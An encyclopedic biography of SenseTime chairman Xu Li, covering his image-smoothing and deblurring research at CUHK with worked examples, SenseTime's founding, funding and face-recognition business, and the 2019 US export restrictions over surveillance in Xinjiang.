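# Xu Li: from computer vision research to chairman and CEO of SenseTime

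## Education and early posts, to 2015

Xu Li (徐立) is a Chinese computer scientist who co-founded SenseTime, an artificial intelligence company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. He is its executive chairman and chief executive officer. Before that he worked in research, first as a student in Shanghai and Hong Kong, then as a postdoctoral fellow and as a scientist at the computer maker Lenovo. Throughout, he studied how computers can extract information from images and repair bad ones.

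Xu is the family name, which Chinese usage puts first, but his name is written in the English order, as "Li Xu", on his papers and his personal web page. The computer science bibliography dblp has numbered entries for nine researchers with that name, including one at a cryptology laboratory in Fuzhou and another at an institute for water security in Saskatchewan. SenseTime's Xu is listed there as *Li Xu 0001*. Xu Bing (徐冰), another of SenseTime's co-founders, is a different person.

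### Degrees in Shanghai and Hong Kong

The most precise dates for Xu's early career come from the prospectus that SenseTime issued for its share listing in December 2021, in the chapter *Directors and Senior Management*. He took a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in July 2004, and a master's in computer engineering there in March 2007. He then moved to the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), where he obtained a PhD in computer science and engineering in December 2010 with research on computer vision and computational imaging. (Shanghai Jiao Tong later took him back part-time: he has been an adjunct professor there since December 2018.)

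SenseTime's current board page, *Corporate Governance*, gives the same dates in nearly the same words, so it is hardly independent confirmation. dblp is a better check, and it also lists a 2010 doctorate from CUHK's Department of Computer Science and Engineering.

### Pictures as numbers

Both of Xu's research fields start from how a computer stores a photograph. A digital picture is a grid of pixels. Each pixel represents a tiny point on the surface of the object in view, according to CUHK's *Annual Report 2011–12*. For a grey picture, the computer stores one number per pixel, commonly from 0 for black to 255 for white. For a colour picture, it stores three, for red, green and blue. A grey photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is stored as a million numbers, and none of them marks where a face ends and the wall behind it begins.

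The simplest clue is the image gradient, the change in brightness from one pixel to the next. If *I*(*x*, *y*) is the brightness in column *x* and row *y*, the horizontal gradient at that spot is *I*(*x*+1, *y*) − *I*(*x*, *y*), and the vertical gradient is *I*(*x*, *y*+1) − *I*(*x*, *y*). Take a row of six pixels that runs from a dark coat to a bright sky:

10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200

The gradients are 0, 0, 190, 0, 0, and the one large value is at the edge of the coat. Most photographs are roughly like this, with small gradients across skies, walls and skin and a few large ones along the outlines of objects.

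Now suppose that the camera moves during the exposure. A point on the object then leaves a line in the picture, and each pixel collects light from several points. A crude imitation is to replace every pixel by the average of itself and its two neighbours (and to leave the flat ends alone). The row becomes

10, 10, 73, 137, 200, 200

with gradients 0, 63, 64, 63, 0. The cliff has turned into a ramp. Getting the cliff back, when all one has is the ramp and no record of how the camera moved, is a typical problem of computational imaging, which uses algorithms to recover or improve a picture after the camera has captured it.

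Computer vision extracts information from images and video, such as whose face a picture shows or how far away a car is. Xu began in this field. His first two papers, both from 2008, dealt with stereo matching, which estimates depth by comparing two views of a scene, and optical flow, which tracks how each part of a scene moves between video frames. By 2010 he was also publishing on blur.

### Jia's group

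Xu did this work in the group of Jiaya Jia (賈佳亞), then a new faculty member in CUHK's Department of Computer Science and Engineering. Jia had finished his doctorate in 2004. According to *Jiaya JIA*, his faculty profile at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), he joined CUHK as an assistant professor that year, became a full professor in 2015 and moved to HKUST in 2024. Like Xu, he later started a company. A draft listing document of March 2026, in its chapter *Directors and Senior Management*, lists him as chairman of a maker of industrial software and AI sensors that he founded in September 2019.

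The prospectus does not name Xu's doctoral supervisor, but it was very probably Jia. The best evidence is the membership page of Jia's group at CUHK, *Current Members*, which lists Xu among the past members as a PhD student from 2007 to 2010 and a postdoc from 2010 to 2013, with "CEO of SenseTime Group Ltd." as his latest position. Professors normally list their own students on such pages, but this one does not explicitly call Jia his supervisor, and the thesis would be stronger proof. The Chinese text of CUHK's *Annual Report 2011–12* explicitly describes Xu as a postdoctoral researcher under Jia's guidance (指導), while the English text beside it has only "his post-doctoral fellow".

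Jia is a co-author of every paper that dblp lists for Xu from 2008 through 2014. This fits, but co-authorship alone would not settle the matter.

Xu has the earliest dates of the six PhD graduates listed on the page of Jia's group. Two of the other five also went to SenseTime, Yan Qiong as a lead scientist and Shi Jianping as a research director.

After his doctorate, Xu stayed at CUHK as a postdoctoral fellow from October 2010 to July 2013. The fellowship began two months before the date of his degree, but universities often confer degrees some time after students finish the work. One project, on software for blurry photographs, began during his doctorate and continued into the fellowship. In slides for the press, Jia (2011) dated it from January 2010 to July 2011 and listed four staff, with Xu and himself working on the algorithms and two master's students on the coding. The funding was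 modest, at HK$60,000 for computer equipment and HK$150,000 for a US patent application. CUHK's feature on the result, *Enhancing Visions of the Past* (2012), credits the technology to both Jia and Xu.

### Tang's Multimedia Lab

SenseTime originated in a different department of the same university. Tang Xiao'ou (湯曉鷗), a professor of information engineering at CUHK from January 1998, established the department's Multimedia Lab in 2001. Tang had a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was prominent in computer vision by the time Xu was a student. In 2009 he won the best paper award at CVPR, one of the field's main conferences. According to the prospectus, this was the first such award to go to Asia.

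Xu Bing, who is about seven years younger than Xu Li, was a PhD candidate in this lab from August 2012, researching deep learning and computer vision. The prospectus discloses family ties between directors but lists none between the two Xus. Another co-founder, Wang Xiaogang (王曉剛), came from a third CUHK department, electronic engineering, which he had joined as an assistant professor in August 2009.

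Nothing in Xu Li's publications indicates that he came from Tang's lab, as the company did. His dblp list, which runs from 2008 to 2017, contains no paper with Tang Xiao'ou or Wang Xiaogang. (Chi-Keung Tang, a co-author of one 2015 paper, is a different person.) Xu may still have known them well, since their groups worked on related problems on the same campus.

### Deep learning after 2012

Xu Bing's subject, deep learning, was about to become dominant throughout computer vision. It learns from examples the decisive steps that researchers had until then mostly designed by hand. To find faces, for instance, they had to choose which patterns of gradients to measure, and to repair a photograph, they had to write a formula for what a good photograph looks like.

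*Introduction to Deep Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Wang, starts with a function *F* that takes a list of numbers *x*, such as the pixels of a picture, and returns an answer *y*. The answer may be a label, such as "dog" or "cat", or another list of numbers, such as a high-resolution version of a low-resolution picture. The same method can therefore serve both computer vision and computational imaging.

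In a neural network, *F* consists of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed operation to the sums (for example, turning negative ones into zero) and passes the results to the next layer. "Deep" means that there are many layers. At the start, the weights are more or less random and the answers are useless. During training, the computer compares the network's answer with the correct one, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for a great many examples. The method for calculating each weight's contribution is called back-propagation, which Wang's slides trace to a 1986 article in *Nature*.

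The idea was already old when Xu was a student, but a contest in 2012 changed minds about it. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network in the ImageNet competition, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. With five guesses allowed per picture, their network missed the right category about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the next best entry. The network needed a large set of labelled pictures and fast graphics processors, both of which had become available only recently. Within a few years most of the field had switched to deep networks.

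### Lenovo and some shorter stays

Xu went into industry during this period, working as a research scientist at Lenovo from August 2013 to March 2015. dblp lists his affiliation as "Lenovo R&T Hong Kong", so he apparently stayed in the city. He also kept publishing with Jia. His first paper on a deep network dates from 2014, and several more followed in 2015, some without Jia.

According to *Xu Li*, a speaker biography from the technology conference CogX, he was also a visiting scholar at Microsoft Research New England and at Adobe's research arm, and worked at Microsoft Research Asia and at the Keihanna Innovation Centre of Omron, a Japanese electronics company. The biography gives no dates or duties for these stays, and neither the prospectus nor the board page mentions them. They are plausible, but were probably internships or visits during his studies and fellowship rather than separate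 jobs, because his dated degrees and posts leave no gap longer than the months between his master's degree in March 2007 and the start of his doctorate later that year.

Xu left Lenovo in March 2015 and joined SenseTime the same month. Tang and Xu Bing had been there since October 2014.

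## Research on deblurring and smoothing images, 2010 to 2015

The papers that won Xu his research prizes all date from his years at CUHK. They are about smoothing, which means removing noise, grain and other small details from a picture without softening the outlines of objects. Over the same years he worked on removing the blur of a shaky camera. The two problems are closely related, because in both the computer has to decide which gradients belong to real edges. (SenseTime's face recognition came from other researchers' work.)

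### Smoothing by counting jumps

The easiest way to smooth a picture is to average each pixel with its neighbours, but this turns edges into ramps, as it did with the coat against the sky. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2011), in *Image Smoothing via L0 Gradient Minimization*, avoid averaging across edges by counting them. Given a picture *I*, they look for the picture *S* that makes this total as small as possible:

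sum of (*S* − *I*)² over all pixels + λ × (number of pixels with a non-zero gradient)

The first part keeps *S* close to the original. The second part is the L0 measure, which counts the non-zero entries in a list of numbers, whatever their size. A jump in brightness therefore adds the same penalty, λ, whether it is tiny or huge. The user chooses λ, and a larger value leaves fewer jumps.

Take a row of six pixels, with brightness now running from 0 to 1:

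0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9

There is one real edge in the middle and a little ripple on either side. With λ = 0.05, three candidates for *S* compare as follows.

| Candidate | Squared differences | Jumps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The row unchanged | 0 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.067 three times, then 0.933 three times | 0.013 | 1 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 throughout | 1.14 | 0 | 1.14 |

The row with one jump scores best for any λ from about 0.0034 to 1.1. The jump grows slightly, from 0.8 to 0.87, so the method sharpens the edge while it flattens the ripple.

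Total variation, an older approach, adds up the heights of the jumps instead of counting them. With a weight of 0.3 on that sum, the same row settles at 0.117 and 0.883. This also removes the ripple, but it reduces the contrast at the real edge because the penalty grows with the height of each jump.

For six pixels, one can simply try all the places where a jump might go. For a whole photograph this is hopeless. The problem is NP-hard, as Nguyen and Brown (2015), in *Fast and Effective L0 Gradient Minimization by Region Fusion*, point out, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Xu and his co-authors settled for an approximation. They introduced a second set of numbers as stand-ins for the gradients, and alternated between two easy steps:

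1. At each pixel, set the stand-in to zero if the squared gradient is at most λ/β. Otherwise copy the gradient.
2. Compute the picture that stays close to *I* and whose gradients stay close to the stand-ins. This has an exact solution, which a fast Fourier transform finds quickly.

The number β sets how strictly the picture must follow the stand-ins. It starts at 2λ and usually doubles after each round. In the first round, λ/β is 0.5, so only gradients above about 0.71 are kept. In the row above, the edge of 0.8 is above this threshold and the ripples of 0.1 are below it. Later rounds have lower thresholds, but by then the ripples are mostly gone. The process takes 20 to 30 rounds, or 3 seconds for a grey picture of 600 by 400 pixels on the authors' PC.

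Most of the evidence in the paper consists of pictures set beside the results of other methods, so readers have to judge much of it by eye. In the one larger numerical test, Xu and colleagues compressed 100 clip-art images as JPEGs, at quality settings from 10 to 90, and then smoothed away the blocky marks that compression leaves. After smoothing, some images saved at quality 40 were comparable to images saved at 90 or more on a standard measure of structural similarity. But clip art suits the method because it consists of flat areas with sharp borders, which the formula favours.

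Photographs are harder to smooth well. Where light fades gradually across a wall, every small step adds a penalty of λ, so replacing the fade with a few abrupt bands can lower the total penalty. The authors acknowledged this over-sharpening. *Image smoothing via gradient sparsity and surface area minimization*, by Liu, Yan and colleagues, later called the same fault "staircasing", but described the method as one of the most popular of its kind. The method also has trouble with small, high-contrast details, such as fluff, because their gradients are as large as those of real edges. Zhao, Wu and colleagues still listed this as a failure in a paper accepted in 2024. The original remedy was to run a different filter first to lower the contrast of the fluff.

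### Recovering a sharp picture from a blurred one

In smoothing, the computer at least has the true edges in front of it. In deblurring it has to reconstruct them. The usual starting point, which Wang and Tao (2014), in *Recent Progress in Image Deblurring*, set out in their review of the field, is the equation

*y* = *x* * *h* + *n*

Here *y* is the blurred photograph, *x* the sharp picture, *n* noise and *h* the blur kernel, a small grid of weights that describes how the camera's movement smeared each point. The star stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel of *x* with an average of nearby pixels, weighted by *h*. For the three-pixel average that blurred the edge of the coat, the kernel is ⅓, ⅓, ⅓.

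Deblurring is difficult when the kernel is known and harder in *blind* deblurring, where it is unknown, because infinitely many pairs of picture and kernel fit the same photograph. A gradual change from dark to bright may be a sharp edge that a moving camera smeared or a soft shadow that a still camera recorded accurately. Assuming that the photograph has no blur always fits it perfectly, and simple methods tend to produce this solution.

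One approach is to find places where the sharp picture probably had a strong edge, and use them to work out how the camera moved. In *Two-Phase Kernel Estimation for Robust Motion Deblurring*, Xu and Jia (2010) found that strong edges can sometimes make the estimate worse. For example, suppose a stripe is one pixel wide, with brightness 200 on a background of 10. After the three-pixel blur, it becomes three pixels of about 73. A program that simply sharpens the borders of the blurred stripe will reconstruct one that is too wide and too dark, and will then fit the wrong kernel to it.

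Xu and Jia therefore scored edges by their usefulness and used the scores to select gradients for estimating the kernel. They then refined the estimate by repeatedly working out which cells of the kernel lay on the camera's path. This meant they did not have to set every weight below a fixed cut-off to zero, which could have erased faint but real parts of the path. Finally, they used the kernel to restore the picture with a formula that tolerates noise.

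The method could handle severe camera shake. On their project page, Xu and Jia showed a photograph restored using a kernel of 95 by 95 pixels, and they offered a trial version of the software for Windows. But they used one kernel for the whole image, which they conceded causes errors when the blur varies across the image, as it does when the camera rotates.

### The 2013 algorithm

Three years later, in *Unnatural L0 Sparse Representation for Natural Image Deblurring*, Xu, Zheng and Jia offered an explanation for why several earlier methods worked, including the 2010 one. While estimating the kernel, all of these methods produced an intermediate picture or edge map with strong, step-like edges and hardly any fine detail. No real photograph looks like this, hence the word "unnatural" in the title. The earlier methods used extra filters or special weights to produce the unnatural picture. Xu,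 Zheng and Jia made it part of the problem itself by adapting the count of jumps from L0 smoothing.

A pure count is awkward to minimise, so the authors replaced it with a penalty φ that approaches it. For a gradient *d* and an adjustable width ε,

φ(*d*) = (*d*/ε)² if |*d*| ≤ ε, and φ(*d*) = 1 otherwise.

When ε is 1, the penalty is 0.64 for a gradient of 0.8 and 0.01 for a gradient of 0.1. When ε is ⅛, the penalties are 1 and 0.64. As ε shrinks further, the penalty becomes 1 for every gradient except zero, as in the L0 measure.

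The program looks for a picture and a kernel that together reproduce the photograph, while keeping the total of φ low and the kernel free of noise. It starts from a rough kernel and proceeds like this:

1. Set ε to 1. Replace every gradient of size ε or less by zero, and keep the others.
2. Compute the picture that best matches these gradients and that also gives the photograph when the current kernel blurs it.
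3. Halve ε and repeat, down to ⅛. The smaller values get more passes (one at ε = 1, then two, four and eight), which makes 15 updates of the picture.
4. Hold the picture fixed and compute a new kernel.

The program goes through this sequence five times, updating the kernel each time. It does this first on a shrunken copy of the photograph and then on larger ones, starting at each new size with the kernel it found at the previous one. It then discards the unnatural picture, which lacks detail, and uses the final kernel to restore the original photograph by a conventional method.

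The method starts with ε larger than ⅛ because the penalty is then smooth and its minimum is easy to find. A small ε creates many false minima, so it helps to start near the right one. Starting with a large ε also makes strong edges emerge early, which is probably why the method needs so few kernel updates, compared with tens or hundreds for rival methods.

To test the algorithm, Xu and colleagues used a public set of 32 blurred images of 255 by 255 pixels, made with eight kernels. Researchers usually score results on this set with an error ratio, which divides the error left after restoration with the estimated kernel by the error left with the true one. Results above 2 generally look wrong. The new method stayed below 2 on 30 of the 32 images (93.75%), the best result of the six methods compared. Because the set is small, a single image changes this percentage by about three points. On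 a second set, with four pictures and 12 kernels for each, the method also ranked first, based on how similar the restored pictures were to the sharp originals.

They also timed the new program, which was written in Matlab, against four others on the same PC. The programs by Krishnan and colleagues and by Levin and colleagues were also in Matlab. Cho and Lee's program and Xu and Jia's own 2010 program were in C++, which usually runs faster than Matlab.

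| Program | Language | 255 × 255 | 800 × 800 | 1024 × 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Lee | C++ | 0.77 s | 5.80 s | 11.53 s |
| Xu and Jia, 2010 | C++ | 0.80 s | 5.73 s | 13.60 s |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Matlab | 25.55 s | 215.08 s | 273.98 s |
| Levin and colleagues | Matlab | 76.69 s | 1,084.12 s | 1,737.37 s |
| Xu, Zheng and Jia, 2013 | Matlab | 1.05 s | 5.78 s | 12.27 s |

At the smallest size, the new program was 24 and 73 times faster than the two Matlab programs, and slightly slower than the C++ programs. At the larger sizes it was about as fast as the C++ programs, although it was written in a slower language. Blur from a rotating camera still took a long time to remove. One such photograph took 1,128 seconds, compared with 1,567 for the previous most efficient method.

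### Telling texture from structure

L0 smoothing keeps large gradients and removes small ones, so it doesn't work for graffiti on a brick wall, where the joints between the bricks may have as much contrast as the drawing. In 2012, Xu, Yan and colleagues addressed this case in *Structure Extraction from Texture via Relative Total Variation* by using the direction of gradients as well as their size.

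They calculated two quantities in a small window around each pixel, giving more weight to pixels near the centre. *D* is the sum of the gradients' sizes, ignoring their signs, and *L* is the size of their sum, with the signs included. In texture, brightness tends to go up and down again, so the gradients cancel in *L* but not in *D*. If the gradients are 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.3, then with equal weights *D* is 1.2 and *L* is 0. Along an outline, brightness mostly changes in one direction. If the gradients are 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0, both *D* and *L* are 0.6.

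The penalty, called relative total variation, is *D*/(*L* + ε), where ε is now a constant of 0.001 that prevents division by zero. It is 1,200 for the texture and about 1 for the outline. Minimising it together with the squared difference from the original picture removes the bricks and leaves the drawing.

To check whether real pictures behave like this, Xu and his co-authors collected 200 images, had five students trace the important edges, and cut out 2.2 million patches of 29 by 29 pixels, with three texture patches for every structure patch. Ordinary total variation gave similar values for both kinds, while the relative version separated them fairly well. This is better support than a few hand-picked examples, although it still relied on the students' judgement of what mattered in a picture.

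The method takes about 2 seconds to process a grey image of 800 by 600 pixels. It cannot distinguish texture from structure when the two are similar in scale, and Xu and colleagues warned that it may remove too much detail from natural scenes. They recommended it mainly for well-lit paintings, drawings and mosaics.

### A network that copies filters

In 2014, Xu wrote his first paper on a deep network, about restoring blurred pictures, with Jimmy Ren, Ce Liu and Jia. *Deep Edge-Aware Filters* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2015) gives SenseTime as the affiliation of its first three authors, Xu, Ren and Yan Qiong, who was the second author of the texture paper. Their co-authors Renjie Liao and Jia were at CUHK.

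Until then, each smoothing method had needed its own program and its own tricks to make it fast. The new paper used one network for all of them. To copy a filter, the researchers took a million patches of 64 by 64 pixels from Flickr photographs, ran the filter on each, and trained the network to turn the original patches into the filtered ones. They did not need to know how the filter worked, and they copied two effects from Adobe Photoshop.

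The network has three layers. The first takes in regions of 16 by 16 pixels and produces 256 numbers for each position, the second combines those numbers, and the third turns them into the output. The network works on gradients instead of colours because training on colours gave blurry edges. For L0 smoothing, using gradients raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a measure of how closely two pictures match, from 28.7 to 34.3 decibels.

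The predicted gradients may not match those of any actual image, so the last step finds an image whose gradients are close to them and whose colours are close to the original's. This calculation is nearly the same as the second step of L0 smoothing. The network replaces the rounds of thresholding, and a single pass is enough.

The paper claims a speed-up of "up to 200x", which is true only of the slowest filters. On a 1080p image, the network was about 240 times faster than one of them and 930 times faster than another. It was about seven times faster than relative total variation and only twice as fast as L0 smoothing. A fast version of the bilateral filter, a common smoothing tool, was twice as fast as the network. The comparison may also favor the network, which ran on a graphics processor, while the other methods ran in their original code, some of it probably written for ordinary processors.

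### Awards, later use and successors

SIGGRAPH Asia, a leading conference on computer graphics, has given two of these papers its Test-of-Time award. The L0 smoothing paper won in 2023. Xu's web page lists the award, and Fox Renderfarm's *Highlights of Day 1 at SIGGRAPH Asia 2023!* (2023), a report by one of the event's sponsors, names the paper among four winners. The relative total variation paper won in 2024, and SIGGRAPH Asia's list of winners names Xu, Yan Qiong, Yang Xia and Jia.

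Xu is the first author of both papers, but according to a note on the L0 paper, he and the second author, Cewu Lu, contributed equally. Lu, Xu and Jia wrote *Combining Sketch and Tone for Pencil Drawing Production*, with Lu as first author. It won the best paper award in 2012 at NPAR, a meeting on non-photorealistic graphics.

On his page, Xu also lists four functions in OpenCV, a widely used free library of computer vision software. One is L0 smoothing, available since version 3.1.0, and its documentation page, *cv.l0Smooth*, cites the 2011 paper. The others convert colour pictures to grey (since 3.0.0), remove small details in repeated passes (3.1.0) and quickly compute a weighted median of neighbouring pixels (3.2.0). Qi Zhang was the first author of the papers behind the last two. Programmers can use all four methods through OpenCV without writing them from scratch.

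Trained neural networks have since replaced hand-designed formulas in the leading methods for both deblurring and smoothing. In 2014, Wang and Tao had already named learning from examples as a promising direction for deblurring. Leading deblurring methods now typically turn a blurred photograph directly into a sharp one, often without estimating a blur kernel.

The older formulas have remained more useful in smoothing. In *Deep Image Prior with L0 Gradient Regularizer for Image Smoothing*, Tran, Bui and Xin (2026) describe deep learning as the state of the art, but note that networks need pairs of original and smoothed pictures to learn from. The smoothed pictures usually come from older filters, as they did in Xu's 2015 paper, and this limits how much the networks can improve. Their method needs no training pictures. It fits a new network to each image and uses Xu's count of jumps to keep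 the result smooth, but with Nguyen and Brown's solver instead of his.

On 120 test images, Tran and colleagues measured an average PSNR of 32.2 decibels for L0 smoothing, 33.6 for relative total variation, 34.4 for the best trained network and 35.0 for their own method. Two other trained networks scored below 30. On ten pieces of JPEG-compressed clip art, both of Xu's formulas beat all four trained networks, though the comparison favoured them somewhat because Tran and colleagues tuned the settings of the older methods but used the trained networks as they found them. The new method again had the highest average, but it took 216 seconds on one small picture, which Nguyen and Brown's solver alone smoothed in a quarter of a second.

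## Co-founding SenseTime and taking it public, 2014 to 2021

SenseTime sells software that recognises faces, objects and events in pictures and video. Xu helped run the company from its first year and was chairman and chief executive when it went public at the end of 2021. It is less clear whether he also founded it.

### Was Xu a founder?

SenseTime calls Xu a co-founder and uses "founder" only for Tang Xiao'ou. According to *Business*, the prospectus chapter on the company's operations, Tang and "other core members" of his CUHK lab started SenseTime together in 2014. Xu had come from Jia's group, so it is unclear whether this description includes him.

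Xu told the *South China Morning Post* that his "aha moment" came in 2014, when he saw a strong case for starting a business with long-standing colleagues from CUHK. Perez's interview, *Meet SenseTime, Hong Kong's first hi-tech unicorn that no one's heard of*, probably dates from 2017, since it gives Xu's age as 35.

*Fortune* gave a different account in 2018, reporting that a group of academics founded SenseTime and then "brought in" Xu to commercialise the idea. But the same short profile lists him as "Cofounder and CEO" and places the academics at "Hong Kong University", a different institution from CUHK, so its wording may not have been very careful.

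The dates come from *Directors and Senior Management* and from another chapter of the prospectus, SenseTime's *History and Corporate Structure*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2014 | Incorporation of the holding company in the Cayman Islands; Tang and Xu Bing join that month |
| 12 February 2015 | Amind, a company that Tang owns, becomes the sole shareholder |
| March 2015 | Xu Li leaves Lenovo and joins SenseTime's senior management |
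| 26 May 2015 | First agreement with outside investors |
| 15 December 2015 | Xu Li and Xu Bing become directors |
| October 2016 | Wang Xiaogang joins and becomes a director |

Xu was therefore still on Lenovo's staff when the company was formed, and he did not directly own any of it in February 2015. Both facts fit the description "brought in" quite well. But he joined within five months, before the first outside investment, and start-ups often call people who join that early co-founders. SenseTime has used the title even more loosely, as it also calls Wang a co-founder although his joining date is two years after the incorporation.

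The dates don't show who had the idea, or whether Xu was already planning the business with Tang while working at Lenovo, though he may well have been. The two accounts are compatible if Tang's circle recruited Xu in 2014 and he changed jobs the following spring.

### Who did what

By 2021, Xu Li was responsible for strategy, business development and daily operations. Tang set the research direction and managed university partnerships. Wang, who is Tang's brother-in-law, supervised the research team as chief scientist, and Xu Bing handled fundraising and investments in other companies.

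Tang did not join the board until August 2021, four months before the listing. Xu Li and Xu Bing had been directors since 2015.

### What the company sold

Face recognition was SenseTime's best-known product. A face recognition program typically uses a neural network to turn a picture of a face into a list of a few hundred numbers. During training, the network learns to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for different people. To check an identity card, the program compares the list for the card's photograph with the list for the person in front of the camera, and accepts the match if the difference is below a set limit. To find someone in a crowd, it compares the list for each face in the video with a database of lists. Raising the limit catches more true matches but also produces more false ones.

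Banks used this to open accounts remotely, according to a 2016 article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. They also needed a test to tell a live person from a photograph or 3D model. Phone makers bought software that improved dark, hazy or blurred pictures, and software that used two small cameras to imitate the soft background of an expensive lens. Xu's research had been on restoring blurred pictures. Video apps bought virtual stickers and filters that beautify faces. Police and city authorities used the software to search surveillance footage for vehicles, dangerous crowding and street fights.

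In 2018, *Fortune* called the Chinese government "a big customer" and mentioned surveillance systems first among SenseTime's products. The 2021 prospectus describes the city software in tamer terms, with examples such as fire hydrants, manhole covers, illegal parking and floods. These descriptions can both be true of the same platform, but the prospectus's examples give little indication of why the company was controversial.

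The number of customers grew quickly. Perez reported more than 400 customers and strategic partners, including China Mobile, Huawei, Xiaomi and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Fortune* reported over 700 corporate clients in 2018. By 30 June 2021, more than 2,400 customers had used the software, including 119 cities and over 30 car companies, and it was on more than 450 million phones. These counts measure slightly different things, and the 2021 customer count is cumulative, so they show the growth only roughly.

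### Money raised and money earned

SenseTime raised about US$5.2 billion in twelve rounds before its listing. The table shows six of them. Each valuation is the price per share multiplied by the number of shares after the round.

| Round | First agreement | Raised, US$ million | Valuation, US$ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | May 2015 | 11 | 206 |
| B-2 | December 2016 | 335 | 1,614 |
| C-2 | April 2018 | 533 | 3,156 |
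| C++ | September 2018 | 654 | 6,299 |
| D | July 2020 | 1,600 | 10,099 |
| D+ | September 2020 | 703 | 13,012 |

SoftBank's Vision Fund, a Japanese-run technology fund, was the largest outside shareholder, with 14.88% just before the listing. A subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba held 7.59%. SenseTime had spent about 53% of the money raised from investors by late November 2021, so it was not short of cash when it went public.

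Revenue was about 1.85 billion yuan in 2018, 3.03 billion in 2019 and 3.45 billion in 2020. Annual growth slowed from 63% to 14%. By then SenseTime was the largest AI software company in Asia by revenue, according to Frost & Sullivan, a market research firm the company had hired for the prospectus.

It also made large losses under International Financial Reporting Standards, including 12.16 billion yuan in 2020. Most of the 2020 loss was not cash, because the company recorded its investors' preferred shares as debt, and each rise in its valuation increased that debt and counted as a loss. Without this and some other items, the loss was about 0.88 billion yuan.

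### Xu's argument at Wuzhen

In November 2016, Xu spoke about computer vision at the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government hosts in Wuzhen. Huanqiu's *商汤科技徐立:超越人类是人工智能广泛应用的开端* ("SenseTime's Xu Li: Surpassing humans is the start of AI's wide use", 2016) reported the speech in the tone of a press release.

Xu said that businesses could use AI widely before it was right 100% of the time, contrary to what many people thought. His only test was whether a person would do the same job better, and he considered a machine acceptable if its error rate was far below a person's. The article predicted that widespread AI would first replace people in labour-intensive work, which was attractive because Chinese wages were rising, and would also create new kinds of products.

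This claim was reasonable for face recognition at the time. In 2014, Chaochao Lu and Tang had reported that their program could tell whether two photographs showed the same person in 98.52% of cases on a standard test, compared with 97.53% for people. The test also seems sensible for checking identity cards at a bank, because the program does the same job as the clerk.

Xu's test works less well for surveillance. If a program wrongly matches one passer-by in 10,000 and a city's cameras check a million faces a day, it makes 100 false matches daily. A guard who errs ten times as often but checks only 500 faces a day makes one mistake every two days. The program is more accurate on each face but still flags far more innocent people. The test also doesn't address whether anyone should do the job at all, which was the main objection to SenseTime's work for the police.

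### The two interviews of 2018

In April 2018, SenseTime announced that it had raised US$600 million from Alibaba and others. Xu then gave the Chinese business site 36Kr a long interview, which its sister site KrASIA published in English in two parts.

In the first, KrASIA's *$600 million on two things*, he explained how the business had changed. SenseTime began by selling algorithms, then moved to software kits that customers could build into their own products. This worked in Japan, but Chinese companies disliked paying tens of millions of yuan for software. They would bargain a price of 60 million down to 50 million, then demand a bigger discount the next year because the supplier seemed to have done so little for them. They were more comfortable buying equipment, so Xu wanted to work with partners to sell complete systems, such as different face recognition gates for offices, airports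 and hotels.

He also defended the cost of building SenseTime's own software for training networks instead of relying on Google's TensorFlow. The company had over 8,000 graphics processors and spent hundreds of millions of yuan a year on its computing centre. As an example of the benefit, he described phones with two cameras, to which manufacturers usually added a holder costing a few dollars to keep the cameras precisely aligned. A company that controlled the whole training process could teach the network to cope with imperfect alignment, so the phone would not need the holder.

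This became the core of the company's strategy. By 2021, SenseTime was training very large vision networks, one with over 30 billion adjustable weights, and deriving smaller ones from them for particular tasks. The smaller networks needed much less data, which helped with rare events such as a road caving in. The company counted more than 22,000 commercial models by June 2021, though that number doesn't show how many earned much.

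In the second part, KrASIA's *How to make money from the digitization of the physical world*, Xu made his boldest financial claims. He said revenue had grown by 400% for three years in a row, that the company had made a profit in 2017, and that each of its four business lines brought in about 100 million yuan. The total would be about 400 million yuan, which is at least plausible compared with the 1.85 billion reported for 2018. The profit is harder to check, because the prospectus accounts start in 2018 and Xu did not say how he measured it.

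Xu expected surveillance cameras in buildings and airports to be connected to each other in future, and data to flow freely between cameras, phones and satellites. Cities could then predict crowds and direct traffic. He thought the government might have to lead data sharing by removing sensitive details from its own data and releasing the rest to the public, but that nobody could force companies to share theirs.

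Xu was more cautious about personal data. He said it was sensitive and hard to turn into a business, and that people would be alarmed if a company knew their door was broken and tried to sell them a new one. He said commercial profiles should contain a person's attributes but not their identity. For example, a company might advertise dumplings to someone who looked like they came from north-east China. Xu meant this example to be harmless, but it involves guessing people's origins from their appearance, and a much more serious version of that became the centre of the American case against SenseTime.

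### Honours

Xu received most of his business honours in these years. *Fortune* ranked him in the top ten of its global 40 Under 40 list in 2018, and *Fortune China* included him in its own list every year from 2017 to 2021. Ernst & Young named him the technology winner of its Entrepreneur of the Year award for China in 2018. In 2019 he won a Hong Kong InnoStars Award from Our Hong Kong Foundation, a think tank. He also became an adjunct professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong during this period.

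### The American export restrictions of 2019

In October 2019, the US Commerce Department put SenseTime on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send American technology to organisations on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), added 28 Chinese organisations, of which 20 were police bodies in Xinjiang, a region in western China, and eight were companies.

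The department wrote that all 28 had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in a campaign of repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, with the police carrying out the campaign and the companies enabling it. The rule requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", a much lower standard than proof in court. The notice did not give the facts about SenseTime in particular, so an outsider cannot judge from it how strong the case was.

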